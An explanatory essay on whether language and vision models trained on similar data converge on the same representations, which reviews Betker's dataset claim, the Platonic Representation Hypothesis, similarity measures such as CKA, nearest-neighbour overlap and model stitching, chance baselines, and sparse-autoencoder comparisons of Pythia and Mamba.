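# Do AI models trained on similar data become the same model? Convergent representations and the case for data as what models inherit

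## What is claimed when people say the dataset determines the model?

A neural network gets its behavior from training on examples, and two networks of quite different design often turn out alike when they train on the same examples. Some researchers hold that the training data determines the finished model and that the rest of the design hardly matters. James Betker (2023) stated this view very bluntly in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. He had worked for almost a year at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and had trained a great many generative models there (models that produce text, images or sound). He wrote in June 2023 that, given the same dataset, enough weights and enough training time, pretty much every model "converges to the same point". He concluded that the dataset and "nothing else" determines how a model behaves, which rules out the architecture and the training settings.

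Betker gave two examples, both about generating images. First, he reported that sufficiently large convolutional networks and vision transformers produce the same images. A convolutional network processes a picture by sliding small filters across it, so each step looks at a small neighborhood, while a vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch draw on every other. Second, he wrote that autoregressive and diffusion models produce the same images. An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before it, while a diffusion model starts from random noise and cleans it up over many steps.

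Betker meant this to cover incidental facts as well as the main content of the data. In his account, a model learns what a dog is, but also which photos people tend to take and which words they commonly write down. He even said that product names like ChatGPT or Claude really refer to datasets.

The post is five short paragraphs long and contains no data. It has no side-by-side pictures, no list of the models he compared, and no measure of how close "the same" was. It is the impression of someone with unusual experience, which is worth something but hard to check. "Enough weights and training time" is a loose condition, so a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that one model was too small or stopped training too early. The image examples can be tested, though, since anyone with the computing power can train both kinds of generator on one dataset and compare the pictures.

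The post still spread, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted most of it in April 2024. Jack Morris made a similar argument at greater length in a 2025 essay, *There are no new ideas in AI*, which Freethink reprinted. Morris counted four breakthroughs behind today's language models and tied each to a new source of data: labeled photographs, then the text of the web, then human ratings, then automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers. He suggested that if nobody had invented the transformer, some other architecture would have learned from the web.

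Morris's main evidence on architecture is a project whose researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a design that reads text in order and carries forward a fixed-size memory. It eventually performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. Morris read this as a hint that any dataset limits what a model can learn from it. That may be right, but the example is weaker than it looks. Two models with equal scores can get different questions wrong. The researchers also tried hundreds of variants, and presumably most of those did worse on the same data.

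### What a training run consists of

People who say the dataset determines the model are claiming that the data matters and the rest of the training recipe doesn't. The recipe is everything a person would have to specify to carry out a training run.

The architecture is the design of the network, meaning how many layers it has and what each layer computes, and the designers fix it before training begins. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They start out random, and a mid-sized language model has several billion of them. During pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, a language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. An algorithm called the optimizer then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. Next-token prediction is the model's objective.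 An image classifier has a different objective, such as naming the object in a photo.

The data mixture is the list of sources, such as web text, computer code and scientific papers, and the proportion of each. Finally, the seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order in which the data arrives. Changing only the seed gives the cleanest comparison available, because neither the architecture nor the data mixture can explain any differences between the resulting models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses PolyPythia, a collection for which van der Wal and colleagues trained the same small language models several times, with a new seed each time.

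Post-training follows pretraining and turns a text predictor into something like an assistant. Developers train the model further on example conversations, human judgments of its answers, or rewards for solving problems correctly.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the parts easier to see because it changes one and holds the others roughly fixed. The team started from Olmo 3 7B, a transformer from the Allen Institute for AI with an openly published recipe. A transformer relies on attention, which gives each token direct access to earlier tokens. The team replaced three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent layers, which pass along a running summary. They kept the rest of the recipe as close as they could, though the new model has 7.0 billion weights instead of 6.8 billion and they altered a few training settings.

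The hybrid reached the transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, after 49% fewer tokens. This fits Betker's view, since he described everything other than the dataset as a means of delivering computation efficiently, and an architecture that needs half the tokens is more efficient. But the two models still differed after 6 trillion tokens of pretraining. The hybrid scored 35.7 to the transformer's 31.2 on a harder version of the exam, but 17.1 to the transformer's 19.6 on coding problems. Six trillion tokens was enough to produce a usable model, even if more training might have made the two converge, and the models people use all stop training somewhere short of the limit Betker had in mind.

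Post-training complicates the 2023 claim in a different way, for a reason Betker himself gave in *The Paradigm* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and receives a reward when they work. Betker wrote that a model trained this way learns a policy, a way of choosing its next step to reach a goal, and no longer learns to model a distribution of data. The reward function defines which goals count. Two developers could start from the same pretrained model, reward different things, and get different models.

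Whether this contradicts "nothing else" depends on how broadly "data" is defined. Morris counts human ratings and automatic checkers as data sources, and under that definition there is no contradiction. But the claim is then less informative, because much of what would otherwise count as the objective now counts as data. It is more informative if the data mixture means the sources a model trains on and their proportions, and a reward function is part of the objective.

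### What a representation is

Betker compared outputs. Much of the research on convergence compares what happens inside the models instead, and that requires the notion of a representation.

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a vector of numbers called activations. Such a vector is the model's representation of the input, and in current models it has thousands of entries. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function *f* that takes any input from some domain, such as all English sentences, and returns a vector of *n* numbers.

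Comparing two models' vectors number by number doesn't work, because the 500th number in one model has nothing to do with the 500th number in the other. An invented example with two numbers per animal shows the usual way around this. Suppose one model represents dog as (3, 1), cat as (3, 2) and jellyfish as (−1, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results measures how alike two animals are in this model. Dog and cat give 3×3 + 1×2 = 11, cat and jellyfish give 3, and dog and jellyfish give 0. In this model, then, dog and cat are much more alike than either is to jellyfish.

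Suppose a second model, trained separately, has dog at (−1, 3), cat at (−2, 3) and jellyfish at (−3, −1). Every vector differs from its counterpart in the first model, but the same sums again give 11, 3 and 0. The second arrangement is the first turned by ninety degrees, so the similarities between the animals are the same in both models.

Huh and colleagues call the full table of such products the kernel, K(x_i, x_j) = ⟨f(x_i), f(x_j)⟩, and they call two representations aligned when their kernels resemble each other. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described this comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

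"The same model" can mean different things. Two models may give the same outputs, or they may treat the same inputs as similar, and neither requires matching weights. Two models could group animals identically and still write very different stories about them, so one kind of agreement does not guarantee the other.

### Three claims that people run together

With this vocabulary it is possible to pull apart what people mean when they say that the data makes the model. There are at least three claims in circulation:

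- Claim A: models with different architectures, trained on the same data, become the same model.
- Claim B: models trained on different data also arrive at the same representation.
- Claim C: the data mixture is what one model passes on to the next, and it is what makes models differ.

Claim A is the observation in Betker's post, and Olmo Hybrid is the sort of experiment that bears on it.

Claim B is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. They propose that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, such as text and images, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with texts and photos as shadows of one world. As models grow and take on more tasks, their representations are supposed to capture more of that world. The evidence is disputed. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn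 the same view of the world?* describes how a team at the Swiss university has questioned what the similarity scores in the original work mean.

Evidence for claim A does not carry over to claim B. If models train on the same data and the stronger pairs are more alike, the reason might be that strong models are better at picking up that dataset's quirks. Agreement between models that never saw the same data is harder to explain that way, as Quanta Magazine points out, and agreement between a language model and a vision model is harder still. If claim B held without exceptions, however, claim A would follow, because models with the same data and different architectures would also have to share a representation.

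Claim C is about families of models and borrows its vocabulary from biology. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats trained models as organisms whose descendants may inherit weights, architecture, tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens), training recipe or dataset. Olmo Hybrid was trained from fresh random weights using most of Olmo 3's recipe, including its data. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's finished weights and is trained a little further. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces traits such as license, language and task through family trees of such models, covering about two million models on the Hugging Face platform. The resemblance between parent and child in those trees cannot settle claim C, because the child inherits weights already shaped by the parent's training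 data.

Data can also carry something from one model to another without any copying of weights, because models increasingly train on text that earlier models wrote. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, notes that in documented cases more than 98% of the material in frontier developers' alignment pipelines is synthetic, and he treats training on a parent model's output as a form of inheritance in its own right. This is the most literal sense in which the dataset is passed on. It does not show that the dataset accounts for most of the differences between models, which is the other half of claim C and a question about heritability. Dalla Riva counts the data mix both among the things that descendants inherit and among the things that developers change from one generation to the next.

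Claim A supports claim C, and claim B counts against it. If architecture makes little difference when the data is the same, data is a natural candidate for explaining why models differ. But if models also converge when their data differs, a developer can change the mixture and get much the same model, so data cannot explain the differences either. Claim C therefore needs claim A to be roughly true and claim B to be false, or at least incomplete, for the trait in question, such as skill at algebra or how often a model refuses requests. Claim B could well be incomplete, because it concerns which inputs a model treats as alike, and two models could treat the same inputs as alike and still refuse different requests. The Platonic hypothesis supports what Betker's post says about architecture, but at full strength it also implies that the dataset does not determine the model.

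## How do researchers measure whether two models represent the same thing?

Claims A and B are both about how similar two networks are internally, so testing them requires a way to measure that similarity. Comparing activations number by number fails because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If two neurons are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the activation vectors change but the network's output stays the same. The vectors may also differ in length, since one model's layer might produce 768 numbers per input (its width) and another's 4,096.

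Any usable measure therefore has to ignore some differences, and it matters a lot which ones. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that a measure should ignore only rotations of the whole space (swapping neurons is a special case) and uniform changes of scale. They argued against ignoring every invertible linear change, meaning any stretching or shearing that a linear map could undo, even though the next layer's weights could absorb such a change without affecting the output. When a layer has at least as many numbers per input as there are inputs in the test, a linear map can turn practically any set of vectors into any other, so they proved that a measure that ignores all these changes gives every such representation the same score. Stretching also matters to training. Networks that start from different random weights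 still end up with similar directions of largest variation, and a measure that ignores stretching discards that agreement.

### Comparing kernels

The kernel, the table of inner products from the dog, cat and jellyfish example, avoids both problems. With *n* test inputs, it is an *n*-by-*n* table however many neurons there are, and reordering the neurons doesn't change its entries. It can also be used to compare a vision model with a language model. Huh and colleagues gave images to the vision model and the images' captions to the language model, so the entry K(i, j) is the inner product for the same two items in both tables.

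Their main measure was mutual k-nearest-neighbor overlap. For each input, list the *k* inputs that each model places nearest to it, count how many are on both lists, divide by *k*, and average over all inputs:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ_i |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Here X and Y are the two models' vectors for the *n* inputs, and N_X(i) is the set of *k* nearest neighbors of input *i* in X.

With four inputs and k = 1, for example, model 1 might pair cat with dog and car with truck, so that each is the other's nearest neighbor. Model 2 might have the same nearest neighbors, except that truck's is dog. The models then agree on three of the four inputs, so the overlap is 3/4. Two unrelated models would agree a third of the time, because each input has three possible nearest neighbors.

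Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the whole table instead. Subtract from each model's vectors their average, so that the data sits around zero, and call the results X_c and Y_c. Then, in the linear version that most papers use,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖X_cᵀY_c‖² / (‖X_cᵀX_c‖ · ‖Y_cᵀY_c‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues brought CKA to neural networks and showed that the numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of one kernel's entry times the other's. So CKA is large when pairs of inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. It runs from 0 to 1.

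To apply CKA to the same four inputs, suppose each model represents an input with a single number. Model 1 has cat at 0, dog at 1, truck at 5 and car at 6, and Model 2 has them at 0, 1, 3 and 6, which gives the neighbors above. After centering, the three terms in the formula are 22², 26 and 21, so CKA is 484/546, or about 0.89. Moving the truck toward the dog lowers the neighbor overlap by 25% and CKA by about 11%.

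Neighbor overlap leaves out how far away the neighbors are, what order they come in, and everything outside the *k* nearest. Huh and colleagues defended this by arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They also reported trying CKA first and finding only a very weak trend, so they chose neighbor overlap after seeing that result. CKA includes unrelated pairs, but it gives most of its weight to the few directions in which the data varies most. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) describe another difference in *From Plato to Aristotle*. If one model's distances are an unevenly stretched version of the other's, with the order of all distances intact, every neighbor list is the same, but CKA can drop a lot.

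### Stitching two networks together

Another approach, model stitching, connects part of one network to part of another and tests whether the result still works. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it under that name in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) turned it into a general tool in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. Researchers freeze the front layers of network B and the back layers of network A, put one small linear layer between them, and train only that layer on the task. The stitching penalty is the error of the combined network minus the error of A on its own.

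The layer that joins the two models has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues tested this by stitching an untrained network onto a trained one, and the result performed much worse than the trained network, especially when they were joined at late layers. When they let the whole back half keep training, a random front half could score about as well as a trained one.

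Stitching has three advantages over CKA. The stitching penalty is a loss of accuracy, such as three percentage points, which is easier to interpret than the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and 0.8. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, since A's back half may improve when it gets B's front half. Finally, a stitching layer can drop irrelevant numbers, whereas adding a thousand random coordinates to a layer lowers CKA even though the useful content is the same. The two methods can therefore disagree badly. For image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights, Bansal and colleagues got stitched networks within about three points of the original error, while CKA varied from case to case and could be as low as 0.

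But a low penalty is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small image networks they could feed the output of a late layer in one network into a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy, even though those layers do not correspond in any ordinary sense. They suspect that the joining layer does not reproduce the receiving network's usual input but finds some other input that happens to give the right answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) supports this suspicion by showing that joining layers trained on the task's error can produce activations far outside the range the receiving network normally processes. That paper examines a stricter version, which trains the joining layer to match the receiving network's own activations.

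### Matching features

Kernels and stitching treat a layer as a whole, while feature matching breaks it into parts, usually with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, which ideally responds to one recognizable pattern, such as French text or a closing bracket.

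*Towards Universality* (2024) shows how the matching goes. Its subjects were Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model, both with a width of 768. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of each model, with 24,576 features apiece, and then ran both models over a million tokens of web text and recorded when every feature fired. For each Pythia feature *i* they took the best correlation with any Mamba feature *j*:

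ρ_i = max_j corr(v_i, v_j)

where v_i and v_j list the two features' activations over the million tokens.

The result depends on which model the search starts from. Several Pythia features can have the same best match in Mamba, and some Mamba features may match nothing. *SharedSAE* (2026), which fits one dictionary to several language models, notes that when two dictionaries are trained separately, best matches of this kind give an upper bound on how well any one-to-one pairing could do. With tens of thousands of candidates, some fairly good matches will also occur by chance.

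Comparisons can also make two models look more different than they are. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared across seeds. Two models could therefore look different merely because their autoencoders learned different features, so a fair comparison requires measuring how well two autoencoders trained on one model match each other. The 30% figure may overstate the problem. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the useful signal. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns, and together they occupy regions of the representation space that do reappear.

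### How much similarity is there by chance?

Whether a score of 0.1 is high depends on what unrelated models would score. For neighbor overlap, if two models are unrelated, each of the *k* neighbors in one model has probability k/(n−1) of being on the other's list, so the expected overlap is also k/(n−1). This is 1/3 in the example with four inputs. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and n = 1,024, which gives a chance overlap of 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. An overlap of 0.1 in their setup is therefore about ten times chance.

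The baseline and the score both depend on the number of inputs, though the baseline does not depend on the width. Shi and colleagues measured vision and language models with *k* fixed at 10. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell much faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 2.3 to about 14 times chance. A larger set contains closer neighbors, so the test is finer. When *k* grew in proportion to the number of images, from 10 to 100, the overlap stayed about level.

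A harder problem with CKA is that a bigger model can score higher merely because it is wider. In a sample of n inputs, even unrelated coordinates have some correlation by chance, and its square averages 1/(n−1). CKA's numerator adds up these squares over every pairing of a coordinate in one model with a coordinate in the other, so the total grows with layer width. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the baseline score for unrelated representations therefore grows roughly as d/n, where d is the width, and calls this the width confounder.

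Shi and colleagues give the exact average over random pairings, √(PR_X · PR_Y)/(n−1), where n is the number of inputs. PR is a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary substantially. For pure noise whose width equals n, the average is about one half. Activations in trained networks usually vary in far fewer directions than their width allows, so their baseline is lower, but it still differs from layer to layer.

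The inflation remains even when the models are related. Gröger and colleagues proved, for a simple case in which two noisy representations share a signal, that widening both while keeping the number of inputs fixed pushes CKA toward 1, however weak the signal is. They also passed the same inputs through two unrelated random networks, and raw CKA rose with width.

The other source of inflation is the search over layers. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers, including Huh and colleagues, commonly compare all pairs and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above the average. The excess grows slowly, at most in proportion to the square root of log M for M pairs, and neighboring layers are alike, which reduces the effective number of comparisons.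 Still, deeper models have more pairs to search, and they tend to be wider as well, so both effects inflate scores for the same models that are supposed to be converging.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test, which works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the ordinary score, s_obs, with the inputs properly matched.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model only, so that cat in one model might now sit opposite truck in the other, and compute the score again. Neither model's vectors change, so the width and the number of inputs are the same as before, and only the correspondence is gone. Do this K times.
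3. Put s_obs and the K shuffled scores in one list, sort it from lowest to highest, and take the score at position ⌈(1−α)(K+1)⌉ as the threshold τ. With α = 0.05 and K = 200, τ is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Rescale what is left above the threshold:

s_cal = max( (s_obs − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 )

Here s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1. If a raw CKA is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. A raw score of 0.45 becomes 0, and a perfect score of 1 stays 1.

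If researchers report the highest score across many layer pairs, they need to do the same for the shuffled scores. For each shuffle, they apply the same reordering to all of one model's layers, recompute the score for every layer pair, and record the highest. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still leaves the result somewhat inflated.

On synthetic data with no relationship, the calibrated scores stayed at zero, and the false alarm rate stayed at or below the 5% target. For CKA, the results closely match the formula-based correction in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). Shuffling needs no new formula for each measure, but it assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames from one video, the shuffles have to preserve those groups. In the Platonic data,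 calibration removed most of the increase in CKA with model size but left the increase in neighbor overlap.

Shi and colleagues object to this calibration for CKA when the score is a maximum over layers. The threshold ends up near the highest chance baseline of any layer pair, even if a different pair has the best real score. Suppose a small pair of models has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger pair has 0.55 and 0.40. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from about 0.38 to 0.25, possibly because of one layer with a high effective dimension. Neighbor overlap avoids this problem because its baseline is k/(n−1) at every layer. The objection seems fair, and it means that a CKA trend can disappear after calibration even if the models did converge. Choosing the layers in advance would help, as would a bias-corrected CKA, whose baseline is zero at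 every layer.

### Do the measures pass simple tests?

A similarity measure can correct for chance and still respond to the wrong things. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) used BERT, an early transformer language model, to check measures in two ways. A measure should rate two copies of the model as similar if they differ only in their random seed, and it should rate a copy that has lost important information as different.

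Researchers have compared CKA with two alternatives. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds directions in the two models along which activations rise and fall together, and largely disregards how large those activations are. Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one model's points onto the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap.

PWCCA did badly at matching models trained from different random seeds. By that measure, layer 7 of one BERT was further from layer 7 of a BERT trained from another seed than from any other layer of its own network. Anyone relying on PWCCA would conclude that changing the seed produces a very different model. CKA did much better on this test, and Procrustes was in between.

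In the other check, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, the directions in which its activations vary, starting with the smallest. They recorded when each measure first showed a bigger change than the difference between two models trained from different random seeds. They also trained a simple classifier on the remaining components to tell positive from negative sentences, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

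| Measure | Components deleted before the change stands out | Classifier accuracy by then (80% at first) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA can stay high even when a representation loses most of the information the classifier needed, because it gives heavy weight to the few directions with the most variance.

It is also unclear whether a good measure should ignore the seed. Ding and colleagues compared 100 copies of BERT that had been fine-tuned on the same task with different seeds. The copies' accuracy on a set of trick sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, and the researchers tested whether copies with more distant representations also differed more in accuracy. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. Part of the measures'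 apparent oversensitivity to the seed was therefore a response to real differences. All three measures did poorly on harder cases. None had a correlation above about 0.12 on a test of numerical reasoning, and CKA and Procrustes were at 0.06 or below for image classifiers tested on corrupted pictures.

### Having the same information and using it

Kernel-based scores compare only the vectors at a given layer, so they can miss differences in how later layers use them. For example, two models could have identical kernels for cat, dog, car and truck, so that CKA and neighbor overlap are both 1. The vectors could contain enough information to separate animals from vehicles and also the larger of each kind from the smaller. If one model's later layers made the first distinction and the other's made the second, the models would give different answers.

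*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes representational similarity, which concerns the vectors, from functional similarity, which concerns the parts of the network that produce and process them. Stitching tests functional similarity, but a successful stitch shows only that A's back half can use B's information after a linear translation. B's own back half may use different information. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that checking whether the output is preserved can miss differences on the input side. Two networks may stitch together with no loss of accuracy and still differ in which changes to an image affect them.

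## Do different architectures learn the same features from the same text?

Testing claim A inside language models requires networks trained on the same text but with different architectures. Transformers and state-space models make a good pair because they move information through a text so differently. Attention can go back to any earlier token and picks it by its content. A state-space model such as Mamba has only a fixed-size memory, the recurrent state, and later tokens can't use anything left out of it. A transformer might therefore learn features for looking things up, and Mamba might learn features for deciding what to keep. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) gives this some theoretical support. In a simplified learning problem, attention could find an item by its content with exponentially narrower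 layers than one type of state-space model needed, while state-space models needed less memory to collect items by position.

### One corpus, two architectures

*Towards Universality*, by a team at Fudan University, was the first paper to compare the two designs with sparse autoencoders. The team used Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which are close in size, share a tokenizer and were both trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. The correlation between each Pythia feature and its best match in any layer of Mamba averaged 0.74.

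Because autoencoders are noisy and some good matches occur by chance, the team also ran the search in two easier cases, where the architecture stayed the same:

| Pythia-160M's features against | What differs | Average best correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia | The autoencoders' seed | 0.81 |
| A second Pythia | Also the model's initial weights and data order | 0.76 |
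| Mamba-130M | Also the architecture | 0.74 |

Retraining the autoencoders on the same network lowers the average correlation from a perfect 1 to 0.81. A new seed for the language model lowers it by another 0.05, and a new architecture by only 0.02 more. More than 60% of Pythia's features had about as good a match in Mamba as in the second Pythia, and more than 30% had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95.

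Changing the architecture may reduce feature similarity by slightly more than 0.02. Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so the search had about 590,000 candidates in Mamba and about 295,000 in the second Pythia, and a larger pool gives better matches by chance. The team did not measure how well autoencoders trained on unrelated or untrained networks would match. It did match individual neurons across the two architectures and got correlations near zero, but neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so this is a poor estimate of how well autoencoder features would match by chance.

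The order of the features was also similar. A feature in layer 5 of Pythia usually had its best match around layer 10 of Mamba, so Mamba looked roughly like a stretched version of Pythia. The team got nearly the same results, with slightly lower correlations, when it replaced Mamba with RWKV, another recurrent design. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) adds evidence that matched features are also arranged similarly relative to one another in different language models. But it compares only features that already have a match, so it can't show how many have none.

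The closest matches were mostly between simple features, which makes the result less impressive. The Fudan team had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade each feature's complexity from the passages that activated it most. Features with correlations near 1 mostly fire on a single token, such as a digit, a bracket or a word prefix. Both networks receive the same tokens as input, so it is not very surprising that both have features for individual tokens. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and most features below 0.2 had no discernible meaning. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythias, so their lower correlations are not a sign that architecture matters more for them. Two networks may both have a feature for some theme but differ in how strongly it fires on each example, which lowers the correlation.

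### How far autoencoders disagree with themselves

The 0.81 in the table depends on the kind of autoencoder. The Fudan team used an older kind, which keeps features sparse by penalizing their total activity. Many later studies use TopK autoencoders, which allow only a fixed number of features to be active on each token. Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders much less consistent across seeds. On Pythia-160M, which the Fudan team also used, two TopK autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared only 42% of them. A feature counted as shared only if it matched the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a similar direction, both in the part that detects features and in the part that rebuilds the activations. When they trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer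 training.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, changing only the initial weights. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in almost none. With training on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share leveled off at around 8%. With the older kind of autoencoder, fewer than 1% of features were unstable and roughly 80% were stable, but those autoencoders reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately. A researcher can therefore get a higher agreement score between two models by using a less accurate autoencoder. The reference points from *Towards Universality* avoid this problem because all three come from the same kind of autoencoder.

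The method doesn't produce this agreement on its own. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, the stable features nearly disappeared. Automatic descriptions of the features still scored well on the untrained network, so a high-scoring description is poor evidence that a feature is real.

### The 99.98% figure

In September 2026, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues made a much stronger claim in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They compared Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m, a smaller Pythia model, and classified 99.98% of Mamba's features as aligned. They concluded that the statistics of language, not the architecture, are the main influence on which concepts a network forms.

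They took one middle layer from each model, ran both over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, and recorded only whether each feature fired. For each Mamba feature they then found the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both fire divided by the number where at least one does:

J(m, p) = |a_m ∩ a_p| / |a_m ∪ a_p|

a_m and a_p are the sets of tokens on which the two features fire. If each feature fires on 1,000 tokens and 500 of those tokens are shared, J is 500/1,500, or 0.33.

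The 12,288 Mamba features had best scores ranging from 0.234 to 0.411. The researchers set the threshold for "aligned" at 0.35 after seeing this range, and 12,285 features passed. None would have passed at 0.42. Even the best-matched pair fired together on less than half of the tokens where either fired.

Whether 0.35 is high depends on how often the features fire, which Nagaraj and colleagues do not report. If two unrelated features fire on shares p and q of the tokens, their expected similarity is about pq/(p + q − pq). For features that fire on 1% of tokens this is 0.005, so 0.35 would be far above chance. For features that fire on half of all tokens it is 0.33, so 0.35 would be barely above chance. Features normally fire rarely, which suggests that 0.35 is well above chance. But then it is odd that no pair came close to 1, given how many near-perfect single-token matches the Fudan team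 found. Possibly many features in these dictionaries fire on a large share of tokens. Comparing the result with randomly paired features would have helped settle this, but the researchers leave that baseline to future work.

Pythia's dictionary was also larger than Mamba's, with 32,768 features against 12,288. A larger dictionary offers more candidates, which raises the best scores. A smaller one may have to combine unrelated patterns in one feature, which undermines the study's main finding about how the architectures differ. One Mamba feature fired on timestamps in tables, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", while the matching Pythia feature fired only on the line breaks after such timestamps. The researchers suspect that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine patterns like these, but they concede that the small dictionary could also be the cause.

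*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026), a study of small models trained on market data, corrected a similar mismatch. It first reported 283 features of a certain type in Mamba and 170 in a transformer, using autoencoders with different input sizes. With matched autoencoders, the counts were 115 and 20, a proportionally larger gap. The 99.98% figure therefore adds little to what the Fudan study had already shown.

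### Similar circuits, or the same one?

Induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text, is the standard test case for whether two networks also use their features in similar ways. If a story mentions "Inspector Varga" and "Inspector" comes up again, "Varga" is a good next guess. In a transformer, two attention heads (the units that carry out attention) in different layers usually do this together. The earlier head marks "Varga" as the token that came after "Inspector". When "Inspector" appears again, the later head finds the token with that mark and copies it.

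Mamba has no attention heads, so the Fudan team replaced parts of its internal state with values from an altered prompt and watched how the prediction changed. The state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most by far. In that layer, a short convolution blends each token with the few tokens before it, and the result feeds into the state. The convolution combined "Inspector" and "Varga" but wrote the pair into the state one token late, at whatever word followed "Varga". The team saw this "off-by-one" pattern again in a second task and does not know why it arises. It still concluded that both architectures implement the same induction algorithm, because both store a token together with its predecessor and look it up later.

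Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts. They trained small networks on a synthetic recall task, in which the model sees 32 key-value pairs and then has to give the value for one key. All the architectures saw the same 100,032 examples. At the largest width, transformers gave the right answer a probability of 100%, Mamba 90%, and H3, an older state-space model, about 1%. To find out how each network did the task, the researchers corrupted the key, then restored the original activations one position at a time. Transformers recovered when the activations at the value were restored, so they had stored the pair there for a later layer to find. Mamba recovered only when the activations at the final query were restored, and it did nearly all the computation for the task in a single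 layer.

The solution Mamba learned also depended on its components. Without the short convolution, it failed the recall task completely. In a harder version of the task, where a key and its value need not be adjacent, Mamba without the convolution learned the transformers' two-layer method instead.

The two teams mostly disagree about how much detail to use when describing a computation. Described broadly, both architectures store the pair and then look it up, but they do so in different layers and positions. These differences can have practical effects. Arora and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that the one-layer method can hold fewer pairs as the number grows, and *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that induction needs longer contexts to emerge in Mamba than in transformers.

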